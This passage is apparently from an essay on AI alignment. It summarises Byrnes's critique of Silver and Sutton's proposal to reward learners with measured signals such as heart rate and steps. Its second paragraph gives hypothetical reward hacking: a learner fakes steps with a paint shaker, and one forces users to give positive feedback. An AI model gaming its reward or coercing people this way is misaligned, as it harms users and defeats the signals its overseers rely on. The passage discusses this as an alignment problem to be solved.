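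Byrnes's exchange with David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, separates the two issues. Silver and Sutton propose a reward built from measured signals, such as a user's heart rate, sleep and steps taken, with the user's feedback adjusting how the signals are combined. They conclude that "a small amount of human data may facilitate a large amount of autonomous learning", which is plausible as a claim about quantity. Byrnes imagines a version with 100 adjustable weights. At the illustrative rate of 275 labels per weight, setting them would take 27,500 comparisons, about a fiftieth of Llama 2's count.

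Byrnes replies in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that every setting of those weights would be dangerous. A learner rewarded for recorded steps could strap the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for positive feedback could force the user to give it. If feedback only chooses among bad rewards, more feedback won't produce a good one.

The alternative he is working on would use very little data. He thinks the human genome builds compassion and norm-following into the brain's reward function with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, and that these rewards depend on what a person is thinking as well as what they do. No one yet knows what those lines are.
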